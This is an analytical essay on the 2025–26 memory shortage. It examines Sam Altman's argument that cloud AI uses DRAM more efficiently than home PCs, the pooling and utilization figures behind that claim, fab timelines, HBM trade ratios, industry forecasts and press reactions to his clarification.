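People also use their computers at different times, so a group can share a smaller stock of memory than its members would need separately. This pooling would save memory even if every user needed a private copy of the model.

Suppose that each user needs one 32 GB block 5% of the time, at random and independently of the others. Twenty users then need one block on average, but two or more of them will need one at once about 26% of the time. Meeting the whole group's demand at least 99% of the time takes four blocks, a fifth of the twenty they would own separately.

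Larger groups do better. For *n* users who each need a block for a share *p* of the time, the number of blocks is roughly:

```
blocks = n × p + 2.33 × √(n × p × (1 − p))
```

The part before the plus sign is average demand, and the rest is a reserve for busy moments (2.33 standard deviations above the average covers 99% of cases). With a thousand users, average demand is 50 blocks and the reserve is about 16, and an exact calculation gives a total of 67. The saving is now fifteenfold, because average demand grows in proportion to the number of users while the reserve grows only with its square root. The saving can never exceed twentyfold, because average demand alone is a twentieth of the total if every user owned a block.

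People do not use computers at random hours, however. If all thousand users fit their 72 minutes into the same eight hours, each needs a block for 15% of that period instead of 5%, and the group needs 177 blocks:

| Users | When they use AI | Shared blocks needed | Saving | Share of the pool in use, averaged over the day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | any time | 4 | 5-fold | 25% |
| 1,000 | any time | 67 | 15-fold | 75% |
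| 1,000 | the same eight hours | 177 | under 6-fold | 28% |

The eight-hour case, in which demand in the busy hours is three times the daily average, is closer to real life. *MOLT* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that peak demand over a week was 1.7 times the average in an Azure conversation service, 3.0 times in an Azure coding service and 4.1 times in another record of AI requests. A company with customers worldwide can even out some of this variation, because Europe's working day partly overlaps with America's night.

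Pooling multiplies the saving from shared copies, because the hundred people using a copy at lunchtime are mostly different from the hundred using it at nine in the evening. Even with long conversations and an eight-hour day, the cloud would need about a twentieth of the memory needed if everyone owned their own.

### How busy data centers are

The argument for sharing memory assumes that data centers use it well. Altman's ideal was memory in use 100% of the time, and measured use is far below that.

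*Harvest* (2026) collects several measurements of GPU memory use in data centers. In a cloud provider's cluster that only answered AI requests, GPUs had 43% of their memory in use on average, and half of the readings were below 29%. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reported 42%. Some clusters are much fuller. In one where researchers develop language models, half the GPUs had more than 75% of their memory in use.

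Operators leave some memory idle on purpose. Yang and colleagues studied a single H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, running a model with 24 billion weights. The weights took up 43.9 GiB (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB) and the users' caches took up between 3.9 and 14.8 GiB, which left 20 to 31 GiB unused. An operator can't safely fill that space, because the caches can more than triple within ten seconds, while starting another copy of the model takes minutes. One company's software for adding and removing copies aims for 60% utilization by default, to leave room for a sudden rush.

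Other hardware sits idle because few people use the services it runs. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines about a thousand little-used AI services at the Chinese company Ant Group, which together held about 4,000 GPUs. About 3,000 of these GPUs received no real requests. The company kept their services running for later tests or in case it needed to return to an older version. In an ordinary week, another 1,100 GPUs received requests but stood idle 47.8% of the time, counting only gaps that had already lasted a minute. Overall, the GPUs spent at most about 14% of their time serving users. The researchers deliberately chose little-used services, so this figure doesn't cover Ant Group's busiest models, but it does show that moving memory into a data center isn't enough to ensure it gets used.

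Ordinary server DRAM, which is more like the memory in home PCs, has a similar problem. Cloud companies rent out memory together with processor cores, so once customers have taken all the cores in a server, any leftover memory is stranded. *Aquifer* (2026) cites measurements of 25–35% stranded at Azure and 45% on average at Alibaba. *CXL-ClusterSim* (2026) gives a lower figure for Azure, up to 25%.

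DeepSeek is an example of a well-run service. According to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a translation of the company's own post, its models occupied 278 servers at the busiest point of one day and 227 on average, or 82% of the peak. At night the company moved servers to research and training. A data center can do this because it has other work waiting, which a home PC usually doesn't. But the number of servers assigned to a job doesn't show how heavily they were used. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) warns that even a GPU's own utilization reading can be high for reasons that have little to do with useful work.

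Shi and colleagues simulated lending out the idle time of Ant Group's 1,100 GPUs. Other jobs could use at most about 38% of all GPU time if a paused model could resume within five seconds. If resuming took four minutes, the limit fell below 8%, because the model's own users would otherwise wait too long. The faster method keeps the paused model's weights in the server's ordinary memory, so it frees GPU memory by occupying DRAM, which is a drawback when DRAM is scarce.

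These figures reduce the cloud's advantage in Altman's argument but don't eliminate it. In the previous section's calculation, moving a gigabyte from a home to the cloud gained the equivalent of 0.95 GB in constant use. Using the 43% average instead of 100% lowers that gain to 0.38 GB. The comparison is rough, because the 43% is a share of memory and Altman's 5% is a share of time. It also leaves out batching, which lets each gigabyte in the cloud serve many people at once, so the cloud would still make much better use of memory when running the same AI model.

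### Which memory the cloud could replace

The efficiency argument covers only the memory that people buy for AI. A PC needs much of its memory whether or not it runs AI, and a chatbot in a data center doesn't free any of that. Someone who bought 32 GB to fit a 15 GB model beside ordinary programs could perhaps have bought 16 GB and used the cloud, but someone who bought 32 GB for games would save nothing.

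Data centers can't use existing PC memory sticks. AI processors mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips that a factory packages right beside the processor. Servers also use plug-in DDR5, but of a different type, so a normal desktop stick won't work in them. This rules out the suggestion in GamesRadar+ that data centers could use the RAM in old computers. An idle stick at home could at most help another PC owner who bought it second-hand. The choice is how much of their future output manufacturers should make for each kind of buyer.

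The efficiency argument can even favour local inference when people already own the memory. A gamer with 32 GB who runs a model when the PC would otherwise be idle improves utilization, which is Altman's own standard, and leaves room in a data center for somebody else. Local inference wastes scarce memory when people buy extra for it and then rarely use it. The podcast remark did not distinguish between the two cases.

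### The case for AI at home

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI work home computers could take on, by testing more than 20 models small enough for local use on about a million single questions. For 88.7% of the questions, at least one model gave a good enough answer, which for chat meant matching or beating a much larger model. That figure is generous, because a user would have to know which model to ask every time to reach it. The best single model gave good enough answers to 71.4% of the questions, and a much smaller one, Qwen3-14B, to 60%.

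The difference between those two is expensive in memory. At half a byte per weight, Qwen3-14B takes up about 7 GB and the best model, with 120 billion weights, about 60 GB. At that autumn's retail prices of $14 to $17 a gigabyte, the extra 53 GB would cost $740 to $900 and handle about 11 more questions in every hundred. So a good part of the benefit is available to people who already have an ordinary gaming PC and buy no more memory at all. (These were models from October 2025, and both small and large ones have improved since.)

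Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated a mixed system in which Apple desktops answered the easier questions and a data center the harder ones. Compared with sending everything to a large model in the cloud, it used 64% less energy and cost 59% less, even though the software that sorted the questions was right only 80% of the time. The comparison allowed for batching, with the data center handling 16 requests at once. The researchers point out that most of the saving came from using smaller models. A data center could also send easy questions to small models and batch them, so the result is weaker evidence against Altman than it appears. When the researchers ran identical models one request at a time, Nvidia's B200 data-center chip got 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy from each unit of energy as the Apple machine. The study shows that local models are good enough for a large share of everyday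 questions, but not that homes run them more efficiently.

Most people who want AI at home have other reasons, starting with privacy and offline use. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) also lists slow responses and limited bandwidth as drawbacks of relying on the cloud. For such reasons, Apple runs its AI on the user's device where possible and sends only heavier requests to its data centers. The owner of a local model can also keep using the same version for years, while a cloud company can change or withdraw a model, or raise its price, at any time.

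Utilization doesn't measure any of these benefits, and it counts memory kept ready for use as waste. A data center operator who aims for 60% utilization keeps the other 40% free so that customers won't have to wait, and a PC owner with 16 GB to spare is doing much the same. The data center has the advantage of sharing its reserve among thousands of people, but a shared reserve can't replace spare memory at home for someone whose files must not leave the house.

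The shortage hurts local inference most by raising the price of memory. In 2025 Zhao and colleagues described a server for about $10,000 that could run the complete DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens a second. The model's 671 billion weights take up about 336 GB when compressed to half a byte each. That much memory cost about $700 to $1,000 at retail in autumn 2025 and $4,700 to $5,700 a year later.

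## Can making more memory end the shortage, as Altman proposes?

More production could end the shortage eventually, if AI companies don't buy up the new output as fast as it appears, but it will do little for anyone buying a PC in 2026 or 2027. Micron, one of the three companies that make most of the world's DRAM, has already promised customers more than three-quarters of its 2027 output, and its new chip factories will not add much supply before 2028.

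Altman proposed on X that the world should "ramp up memory production". He did not say who should pay, how fast production could grow or who should get the new memory. Who gets it matters most to PC owners, because manufacturers could double their output and send the whole increase to data centers.

Altman had made a similar argument in February 2024, when he wrote on X that the world needed more fab capacity, energy and data centers for AI than people were planning to build. In October 2025, OpenAI announced letters of intent with the other two big manufacturers, Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, and said both planned to increase production of advanced memory chips. He can fairly say that he has wanted more production for years, but both times the extra chips were for AI.

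### Why new supply takes years

Manufacturers make DRAM on wafers, discs of silicon about 30 cm across, in dust-free halls called cleanrooms. They can raise output by fitting more memory on each wafer or by processing more wafers.

Fitting more memory on each wafer is quicker, and manufacturers were already doing it. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (December 2025) forecast that the industry would ship around 20% more bits of DRAM in 2026. Micron expected its own growth to come mainly from its newest manufacturing process. So production was already growing quickly when Altman called for more, and prices had still kept rising. However, Micron told investors in June 2026 that each new process was adding less output than earlier ones had, according to a transcript on the investing site moomoo.

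Processing many more wafers requires new cleanrooms. As of December 2025, Micron expected a new fab in Idaho to produce its first wafers in mid-2027, a second Idaho fab to be operating by the end of 2028, and one in New York to supply chips from 2030. Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) already included the second Idaho fab, so it will have taken about three and a half years from plan to opening.

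AllMind's *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Earnings Call*, another transcript of the June call, lists long construction times worldwide, too few skilled workers, and complicated rules and permits among the causes.

A new fab also takes a long time to reach full production after it opens. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps over roughly three months, and then the manufacturer has to cut, package and test the chips. Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron's chief executive, said that output from a new fab becomes meaningful only gradually, "starting a few quarters after initial output" (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). A few quarters after mid-2027 would be 2028, and Micron executives also said that meaningful new supply may start to arrive that year (Liang, 2026, *Micron*, a report for the Taiwanese technology newspaper DigiTimes).

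Money is not the main obstacle, at least for Micron. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reports that Micron's quarterly revenue was $54.2 billion, almost five times as much as a year earlier, with a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products) of 87%. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports that Micron had $33.2 billion in cash left from that quarter after paying for its investments. The company plans to spend about $25 billion on plants and equipment in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year and more in the second half, and most of the increase will go into building fabs. In December 2025 it had planned about $20 billion for all of fiscal 2026. It also intends to return all its excess cash to shareholders over time, mainly by buying back shares, which it would be very unlikely to do if it needed the money for fabs. Fortune (2026) made the same point about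 HBM, the stacked memory in AI processors, reporting that more money can't speed up production much because the cleanrooms take years to build.

### The fear of building too much

On the podcast, Altman gave the example of investing $20 billion and getting $19 billion back. One memory fab probably costs about $20 billion. In June 2025 Micron budgeted an extra $30 billion to build its second Idaho fab, modernise a plant in Virginia and add packaging lines.

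A small drop in prices can turn such an investment into a loss. Suppose a $20 billion fab costs another $20 billion to run over its lifetime. It has to sell $40 billion worth of chips to break even. If prices average 2.5% below the break-even level, the same chips bring in $39 billion, and the owner gets back $19 billion of the $20 billion spent on the fab.

DRAM prices have often missed forecasts by far more than 2.5%. Most of a fab's cost is the building and machines, so once a manufacturer has paid for them, it usually keeps producing even when prices are very low, which pushes prices down further. Germany's Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012, both after periods of oversupply. In fiscal 2023, Micron's revenue fell by half and it lost $5.8 billion. In the December 2025 remarks, made during a boom, Micron still promised to be "disciplined" about capital spending.

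Each manufacturer is more cautious about expanding because there are so few of them. If a company with a third of the market spends $20 billion on a fab that raises its output by 10%, world supply rises by about 3%. That could lower the price by 10%, because buyers need a certain amount of memory almost regardless of price. The company's revenue would then fall by 1% (1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99). But if it doesn't build, a competitor may build instead and take its customers, so manufacturers do expand, though more slowly than buyers would like.

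Large customers can take over some of this risk. According to 华尔街见闻, Micron has signed 26 long-term take-or-pay contracts, which require customers to pay for an agreed amount of memory whether or not they still want it. The contracts are worth about $150 billion in future sales, and some run until 2031. Customers have backed them with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits. These contracts protect Micron better than a nonbinding letter of intent would. Micron expects them to bring in at least 35%, and perhaps half, of its revenue through 2030. The rest of its revenue would still be exposed if prices collapsed.

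PC owners are paying as well. The margin at the Micron unit that sells memory for phones and PCs rose from 54% to 88% in nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. At that margin, Micron spends $12 to make memory that it sells for $100. If its costs per gigabyte stayed about the same, its prices nearly quadrupled in that time, and they could fall by almost three-quarters before the margin returned to 54%.

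### What a gigabyte of HBM costs in DDR5

AI data centers affect the supply of PC memory in a second way, because HBM uses much more wafer area per gigabyte than DDR5. In December 2025, Micron put this "trade ratio" at 3 to 1 and said it would rise with each new generation. S&P Global (2026) puts it above three in a June summary of a Micron executive's remarks, so both figures come from Micron. The company benefits from having a technical explanation for high prices, but there are good physical reasons for a ratio well above one.

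Thousands of vertical connections run through each chip in an HBM stack and take up some of its area. Stacking also wastes chips, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of twelve layers has a 99% chance of working, about 89% of stacks will work.

At the 3-to-1 ratio, the DDR5 that the world forgoes is easy to work out. The estimate for Musk's Colossus 2 data center came to about 267 GB of memory for each AI chip:

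```
DDR5 forgone = HBM made × trade ratio
             = 267 GB × 3
             = 801 GB, or about 25 kits of 32 GB
```

For all 550,000 chips, that is nearly 14 million kits. The gigabytes in a data center therefore understate what it takes from the PC market. (Servers also contain ordinary DRAM, where the exchange is closer to one for one.)

This also weakens Altman's efficiency argument. In the earlier comparison, a gigabyte was in use 5% of the time at home and 43% of the time in a data center. But the wafer area needed for one gigabyte of DDR5 makes only a third of a gigabyte of HBM. At those rates, the DDR5 provides the equivalent of 0.05 GB in constant use and the HBM about 0.14 GB. HBM still has the advantage, and batching increases it, but the gain from switching that wafer area to HBM is about 0.09 GB rather than 0.38 GB.

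A rising ratio could absorb much of the new production even if data centers bought no more gigabytes of HBM than before. Suppose HBM takes 20 of every 100 wafers and the next generation raises the ratio from 3 to 4. Making the same number of gigabytes of HBM would then take about 27 wafers. If the industry meanwhile expanded from 100 wafers to 110, nearly seven of the ten new wafers would be needed to keep HBM output the same.

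According to 华尔街见闻, Micron said that a large increase in its HBM prices for 2027 had narrowed the difference in gross margin between HBM and ordinary DRAM. HBM must therefore have had the lower margin, so profitability alone doesn't explain why manufacturers prefer it. The lower margin gives them a reason to move some wafers back to DDR5. But Micron has already contracted most of its 2027 HBM, and expects demand for HBM to grow faster than demand for ordinary DRAM until 2028.

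### Who is first in line

Micron has already committed more than 75% of its 2027 output, and most of its talks with customers are now about 2028, Swain reports. Samsung has sold all the HBM it will make in 2027, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*, published on 6 November. Altman had just met about 50 Samsung executives and had lunch with the head of the SK group, which owns SK Hynix. Neither company announced a new memory deal.

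The Micron unit that serves PCs was the company's only unit to ship less memory in the latest quarter, according to the Tom's Hardware article on Micron's margins. The unit's shipments had also fallen in the quarter that Micron reported in December 2025. This happened while the unit was extremely profitable and production as a whole was growing, so a general increase in production can still leave PC buyers with less memory.

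New memory capacity in China may help PC owners more than the same capacity at a company that has promised its output to data centers. Chinese manufacturers are behind the big three in HBM, so more of what they add will probably be the ordinary DRAM that PCs use. Morales (2026), in *Acer CEO says memory makers are hyping 2030 shortage fears*, reports that Jason Chen, who runs the PC manufacturer Acer, expects cheaper Chinese capacity to bring memory prices down.

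### When might the shortage end?

Micron has the most pessimistic official forecast. On 30 September Mehrotra said that supply would be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and that the company could not see when supply and demand would balance. Its forecasts have steadily worsened since December 2025, when it expected the shortage to last beyond 2026. In June 2026 it expected supply to improve gradually in 2028, though even then it had no date for when the shortage would end. Swain notes that other forecasters in the industry had expected supply and demand to balance in 2028.

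Chen's forecast is much more hopeful. He said in September that memory was tight only at the high end of DDR5, and that suppliers were still raising prices, with some increases hard to justify (Lee, 2026, *Chinese memory supply is disruptive to pricing, Acer's Jason Chen says*). He expected PC prices to keep rising, then start falling in the second half of 2027. TechRadar quotes his longer-term view in its headline, *'It's impossible for the shortage to last until 2030'*.

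Chen Li-bai, the chairman of Adata, which buys memory chips and sells them as finished sticks, is at the other extreme. *Adata boss predicts memory shortages and soaring DRAM prices will persist* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that he thinks the shortage could last another decade despite the new fabs.

The market research firm TrendForce forecasts only the next few months. It expected the contract price of ordinary DRAM to rise by another 10% to 15% in the last quarter of 2026, with increases slowing but supply still short. All four forecasters have something to sell:

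| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Forecast | Interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Micron | 30 September | Tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, with no end in sight | Sells memory, and can sign better long-term contracts if customers fear a shortage |
| TrendForce | 30 September | Prices up 10–15% in the fourth quarter | Sells market research |
| Jason Chen, Acer | September | PC prices fall from the second half of 2027; no shortage in 2030 | Buys memory, and wants suppliers to charge less |
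| Chen Li-bai, Adata | July | Perhaps another decade of shortage | Sells memory sticks, and gains on its stock of chips when prices rise |

Jason Chen accuses the memory manufacturers of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins. They have a motive to do so, but Micron's spending suggests that it believes its own forecast. Most of this year's increase in spending is going into fabs that will not earn anything for years, and a company that privately expected a glut in 2028 would be foolish to build them. Chen's own forecast both helps and hurts Acer's sales. He predicts that PC prices will rise until late 2027, which gives customers a reason to buy now, and then fall, which gives them a reason to wait.

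The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Micron is talking about all memory, with the largest AI companies as its main customers, while Chen is mostly talking about PC parts. PC memory could start to get cheaper in late 2027, as Chinese output grows and buyers make do with less, while HBM remains scarce. I would trust Micron more on data centers and Chen more on PCs. I would trust the chairman of Adata least, since no one can predict this industry a decade ahead.

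Memory prices could also take years to return to their old level once they start to fall. If the price of a $450 kit fell 20% every quarter from July 2027, which would be a severe slump for DRAM, it would not get back to its 2025 level of about $70 until autumn 2029.

### Will demand absorb the new memory?

Whether making more memory can end the shortage depends in the long run on demand. Data centers are already saving memory. TrendForce found that cloud companies and server manufacturers had moved some servers from 96 GB and 128 GB memory modules to 32 GB and 64 GB ones since the first half of 2026, according to Swain. Many of these companies would presumably go back to the larger modules if prices fell. So the first new output may go to servers that are short of memory, which would keep prices from falling far.

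New products may also increase demand for memory. Mehrotra said that cars that can drive without a human ready to take over typically need more than 200 GB each, and that humanoid robots will need similar amounts. A million such cars would use as much memory as about 6 million 32 GB kits. Micron benefits when people expect high demand, but even if it is wrong about robots, AI alone could absorb several years of growth in supply. In December 2025, Micron forecast that the HBM market would grow from about $35 billion in 2025 to around $100 billion in 2028, which is more than the value of all DRAM sold in 2024.

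Demand could also turn out lower. PC Gamer's *Report claims OpenAI spending cuts have 'hit' memory prices*, from earlier in 2026, mentions a Google algorithm that was supposed to cut the memory AI needs to a sixth. It adds that nobody knows how much of the price increase comes from panic buying and profiteering, and that if most of it does, a change of mood could bring prices down without any new fabs. When OpenAI cut its spending that spring, though, some PC memory kits had become cheaper since their peak and others had not. The article concluded that there were too many other sources of demand for one company's cuts to be decisive.

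Altman's proposal would therefore work best if manufacturers kept building and the AI boom then slowed down. Manufacturers fear that outcome most, because it would leave them with new fabs and falling prices. Take-or-pay contracts persuade them to build more, but the customers who signed get the memory from those fabs first. PC owners, who can't sign such contracts, get cheap memory when manufacturers have built more than their big customers want, and after 2023 manufacturers are trying hard not to let that happen again.

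## Why did outlets find Altman's answer unconvincing?

The outlets that doubted Altman's answer mostly suspected him of trying to save face, and one added that his calls for more memory had produced nothing so far. Many critics had already objected to his remark because OpenAI, which sells AI that runs in data centers, competes with PC owners for memory. Open disbelief was less common than the earlier mockery. Of eight articles about the answer, three were sceptical, five mostly relayed it, and none took Altman's side.

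### The verdicts

On 5 November, Alex Blake called Altman's solution to the RAM crisis "unconvincing" in a TechRadar headline and asked below it whether Altman was clarifying his comments "or just trying to save face". The doubts about his solution and his motives are separate. Altman might sincerely want everyone to have more memory but have no good way to bring that about, or he might have called for more production only to stop the jokes, though it could still be the right remedy.

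Blake also summarized the podcast remark as criticism of "people using RAM sticks in their home PCs", so readers who relied on that summary would have thought Altman's answer was a bigger reversal than it was. TechRadar labelled Blake's article as news. It had done the same two days earlier with Moore's article, which sided with Musk.

Amprazis (2026) was harsher in *Τρέχει να τα μαζέψει ο Altman*. Writing for the Greek site Techmaniacs less than six hours after Altman agreed to the new name, he called the answer clumsy "damage control" and compared it to the excuse "Darling, it's not what you think". He said the answer did not persuade people who had seen the interview, and that most of the public thought AI companies wanted to gather the world's RAM in their data centers. It is unclear how anyone could have measured either reaction so quickly.

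Amprazis was also careless with the details. He quoted Altman as saying that home memory is terrible "when there is a shortage in data centers", but Altman had talked about the world's limited supply. The altered version turns a claim about what is best for the world into a customer's complaint about his own supplies, which makes Altman's later answer look less honest. Amprazis also treated Altman's line about people keeping control of the future as damage control, but it came from the post about superintelligence, more than three hours before the rename.

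József Ledneczki made the most specific complaint, in PCWPlus' Hungarian article of 5 November, *Sam Altman végre megszólalt, miután mindenkit kiborított a RAM-okkal kapcsolatos megjegyzésével*. Altman claimed to have argued for more memory production for a long time, and Ledneczki replied that there was no tangible result yet. That is a fair description, but new fabs take years to build, so even a very effective campaigner who started in 2024 would have had little to show by late 2026.

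Ledneczki also wrote that OpenAI profits considerably from squeezing the hardware market. But the companies that clearly profit are memory manufacturers such as Micron, which has an 87% gross margin. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024 and between $8 billion and $12 billion in 2025, according to figures Kotaku (2026) collected, and expensive memory adds to its costs.

The other five articles were milder:

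- Free Press Journal wrote that Altman had "clarified" his position, which accepts his own description of what he was doing.
- 凤凰网科技 read him most carefully. Its reporter noted on 4 November that he had not denied that data centers make better use of memory, and that his clarification relied on more production to ease the competition between PCs and data centers.
- IBTimes UK's *'RAM Altman' Fires Back!* (2026) presented the affair as reviving fears for the future of powerful home computers. The headline has Altman attacking "claims" that people took him out of context, although he was the one making them.
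- Bentley, writing after the Semafor interview, limited himself to some light teasing, with "reckons" and "actually" in the headline.
- Austin Wood, reporting on the same interview for GamesRadar+, joked about RAM "always ramming in a data center". He also pointed out that Altman had defended himself by repeating the argument that started the row.

GamesRadar+ had been much angrier before Altman's answer. In an opinion article on 2 November, Duncan Robertson accused Altman of wanting to steal RAM from gaming PCs and called AI companies out of touch with their effect on consumer technology. According to Robertson, Altman thought it terrible that RAM for gaming exists and wanted more of the supply to go to training AI models. But Altman was talking about inference in the passage that caused the row, and mentioned neither gaming nor training, which is the process of creating a model. Wood's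 report two weeks later was still mocking, but it described Altman's position accurately.

### A buyer and a seller

The objection that OpenAI has an interest in the matter dates from the first day of coverage. On 30 October, Andrew Freedman wrote for Tom's Hardware that Altman "has data centers full of memory", yet seemed to think the problem was the 32 GB in the reader's desktop. Freedman was writing about the podcast remark, before Altman's November reply. The reply did not address the objection, because Altman did not mention the memory OpenAI uses in the posts that most outlets quoted.

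OpenAI buys memory, so it wants memory to be cheap and plentiful. But it also sells AI over the internet and may lose a customer whenever somebody runs a good enough model at home, so it gains if PC memory stays expensive. The podcast remark suited both interests, because if people put less memory in their PCs, OpenAI would face less competition for chips and have more potential customers. The answer on X suits only OpenAI's interest as a buyer, because if manufacturers made "tons of memory", OpenAI would pay less for its own, but AI at home would become cheaper too.

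Claire Burch took the suspicion about the seller furthest in a February 2026 article for Contrary Research. She argued that AI companies such as OpenAI seemed to be buying more memory than they needed, and that the threat from AI that runs on people's own devices might give them a reason to engineer a shortage.

That would be an expensive plan. Suppose OpenAI needs a million new AI chips in a year, each with 267 GB of memory, as in the estimate for Musk's Colossus 2. If the shortage adds $5 to the price of a gigabyte, which is less than half of the rise in retail prices, then:

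```
extra cost of memory  = 1,000,000 × 267 GB × $5    = $1.335 billion
one subscriber's fees = 12 × $20                   = $240 a year
subscribers needed    = $1.335 billion / $240      = about 5.6 million
```

OpenAI would have to win 5.6 million subscribers who would otherwise have run a model at home just to cover its own higher costs, and still more to pay for answering their questions. The number of chips and the $5 are assumptions, and rivals would also face higher costs, which might let everyone raise prices. Still, it would be strange for a company that depends so heavily on memory to want it scarce.

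OpenAI's own statements support the same conclusion. Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, told a forum in Washington on 24 March 2026 that memory was now the bottleneck in building AI infrastructure, as electric power had been before (Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Lightcap Sees Memory Shortage as Bottleneck Risk for AI* (2026)). This is weak evidence, because Lightcap would hardly have admitted to a secret surplus. OpenAI's behaviour is somewhat better evidence. In August 2025 it gave away two gpt-oss models for people to run on their own hardware, and designed the smaller one to fit on machines with 16 GB of memory.

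A milder objection is that Altman may be sincere but biased, since people who run a business tend to notice the arguments that favour it. He spends his days trying to find hardware for ChatGPT, so an idle memory stick in somebody's bedroom may well look like a waste to him, and he could overlook what it is worth to its owner. This seems more likely than an engineered shortage, and it fits with his admission at Semafor that there were other things to consider.

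### Letters that did not oblige anyone to buy

The best-known fact behind the objection is that OpenAI has two letters of intent, with Samsung and SK Hynix, with a target of up to 900,000 wafers a month. That was reportedly 40% of world output, which would put the world total at about 2.25 million wafers a month.

Other buyers had understandable reasons to be frightened. If world output was 100 units in 2025 and grew by 20% in 2026, as Micron forecast, OpenAI would have left 72 units for everyone else by taking 40% of the 120. That is 28% less than other buyers shared in 2025, ignoring the memory that OpenAI already used. But other buyers would have lost nothing if all of OpenAI's wafers had come from the new capacity that the two manufacturers were planning.

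But the letters were not purchases, and in late March 2026 Kotaku reported that OpenAI had not actually bought the memory. By then several of OpenAI's other large plans had shrunk. One was a deal with Nvidia that also began as a letter of intent. Another was a bigger data center in Abilene, Texas, part of Stargate, the building programme that the Korean memory was meant for. The table uses Kotaku's account for the last column:

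| Plan | Size when announced | Position at the end of March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory from Samsung and SK Hynix | Up to 900,000 wafers a month | Letters of intent, with no purchase |
| Investment from Nvidia | Up to $100 billion, in instalments | Nvidia's chief executive said that a $30 billion investment was probably the last |
| Larger data center in Abilene | An expansion of the existing site | Reportedly cancelled, with Microsoft building next door |

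Oracle, OpenAI's partner in Abilene, disputed the reports of a cancellation. The failure of the Nvidia deal shows how little a letter of intent can guarantee, though it doesn't prove that the memory letters would fail too.

OpenAI didn't buy 40% of the world's memory, as many angry posters assumed it had, but that doesn't mean it uses very little. Bloomberg points out that OpenAI and other AI companies take up memory by buying millions of Nvidia's AI processors, which come with memory attached. In those purchases, the memory manufacturer's customer is Nvidia. OpenAI also rents computing power from companies that buy the hardware themselves. Its real share of the world's memory therefore can't be calculated from the letters, and may not appear in any manufacturer's customer list.

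### How much of the shortage is OpenAI's doing?

A non-binding letter can still raise prices. If a PC manufacturer reads that one company may take 40% of the supply, it has good reason to order early and keep extra stock. Its competitors then do the same. Each order makes memory scarcer, and the price rises before OpenAI has paid for any wafers.

The timing of the price rise fits this explanation. PC Gamer tracked a 32 GB Corsair kit that had already reached $410 in December 2025. If that kit is comparable to the one that rose from about $70 to $450 over the year, about 90% of the increase came within roughly three months of the letters. But they may not be very comparable, since a Kingston kit of the same size sold for about $515 to $657 in February and March. Other AI companies were also expanding that autumn, so the timing can't show how much of the rise OpenAI caused.

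In spring 2026, OpenAI closed its video tool, Sora, and appeared to be cutting costs, which allowed a rough test of whether its spending affected memory prices. The Telegraph, a British newspaper, reported that OpenAI's cuts had lowered them. PC Gamer checked the claim against its own records. The Corsair kit had fallen to $370 and a 16 GB Kingston kit had fallen from $350 to $261, but the larger Kingston kit showed no clear fall. PC Gamer also doubted that the cuts could have affected shop prices so quickly.

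Seven months later, memory was still no cheaper. If OpenAI's demand had been the main thing keeping prices high and had really fallen, memory should have become much cheaper by then. This evidence is inconclusive, because OpenAI may have started buying more again over the summer. Lightcap had also called memory the bottleneck on 24 March, the day Sora closed, so OpenAI may have been cutting spending while still wanting all the memory it could get.

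Share prices are mixed evidence of the letters' effect on the market. Kotaku reports that in March SK Hynix's shares fell by 14%, Samsung's by almost 20% and Micron's by almost 21%. Some people on X took this as proof that the letters had been holding up the market. Micron's shares fell furthest, although it was not a party to the letters. It would still have suffered if Samsung and SK Hynix had suddenly had a lot of memory to sell, but Kotaku also mentions two other causes, the war between the United States and Iran and Google's memory-saving algorithm, TurboQuant. Joseph Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, said at the time that the shortage was getting worse and that customers were paying in advance for large orders, and Micron's results since then have proved him right.

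Kotaku expected other companies to take over whatever OpenAI gave up, and named Google, Microsoft and Anthropic among the candidates. Abilene was an early example, since Microsoft started building on the same tract of land. Musk's xAI and the customers who have already reserved most of Micron's output for 2027 also belong on the list. Most plausibly, OpenAI's letters helped start the rush for memory in late 2025 and the whole AI industry has kept it going. PC owners who blame Altman personally for the price of a memory kit overstate his role.

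### What his motive does and doesn't affect

The best reply to the self-interest objection is that an argument can be correct even if the person making it benefits. A car dealer who says a customer's old brakes are dangerous wants to sell a new car, but the brakes may still be dangerous, so the customer should have someone else check them.

Altman's motive therefore matters more when outsiders can't check what he said. Anyone can verify that one copy of a model in a data center serves many people, so his motive doesn't matter there. But he gave no source for the 5% figure and had a reason to choose a low number, so sceptics were right to discount it. His statement that he wants people to have plenty of memory is even harder to check, because it is about his own wishes.

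Unusually, Altman's interest makes the proposal to make more memory more believable, because a company that calls memory its bottleneck obviously wants more of it. He was already asking for more chips long before the backlash over PC memory. Daniel (2024), in *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*, reported that he wanted to raise up to $7 trillion for an AI chip project, enough for some 350 memory fabs at $20 billion each. So TechRadar's suspicion that he was only trying to save face is probably wrong about this part of the answer.

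The proposal is little evidence of how much he cares about PC owners, because he would want more memory even if he had never thought about them. To persuade the sceptics, he would have had to offer something that required OpenAI to give up some of its money or chips. The obvious offer, a binding contract to help a manufacturer pay for a new fab, would have answered Ledneczki's complaint about results, but it would also have put OpenAI ahead of PC owners in the queue for the fab's output. An offer to leave part of that output for ordinary PC memory would have been more convincing, but Altman's posts contained nothing like it.
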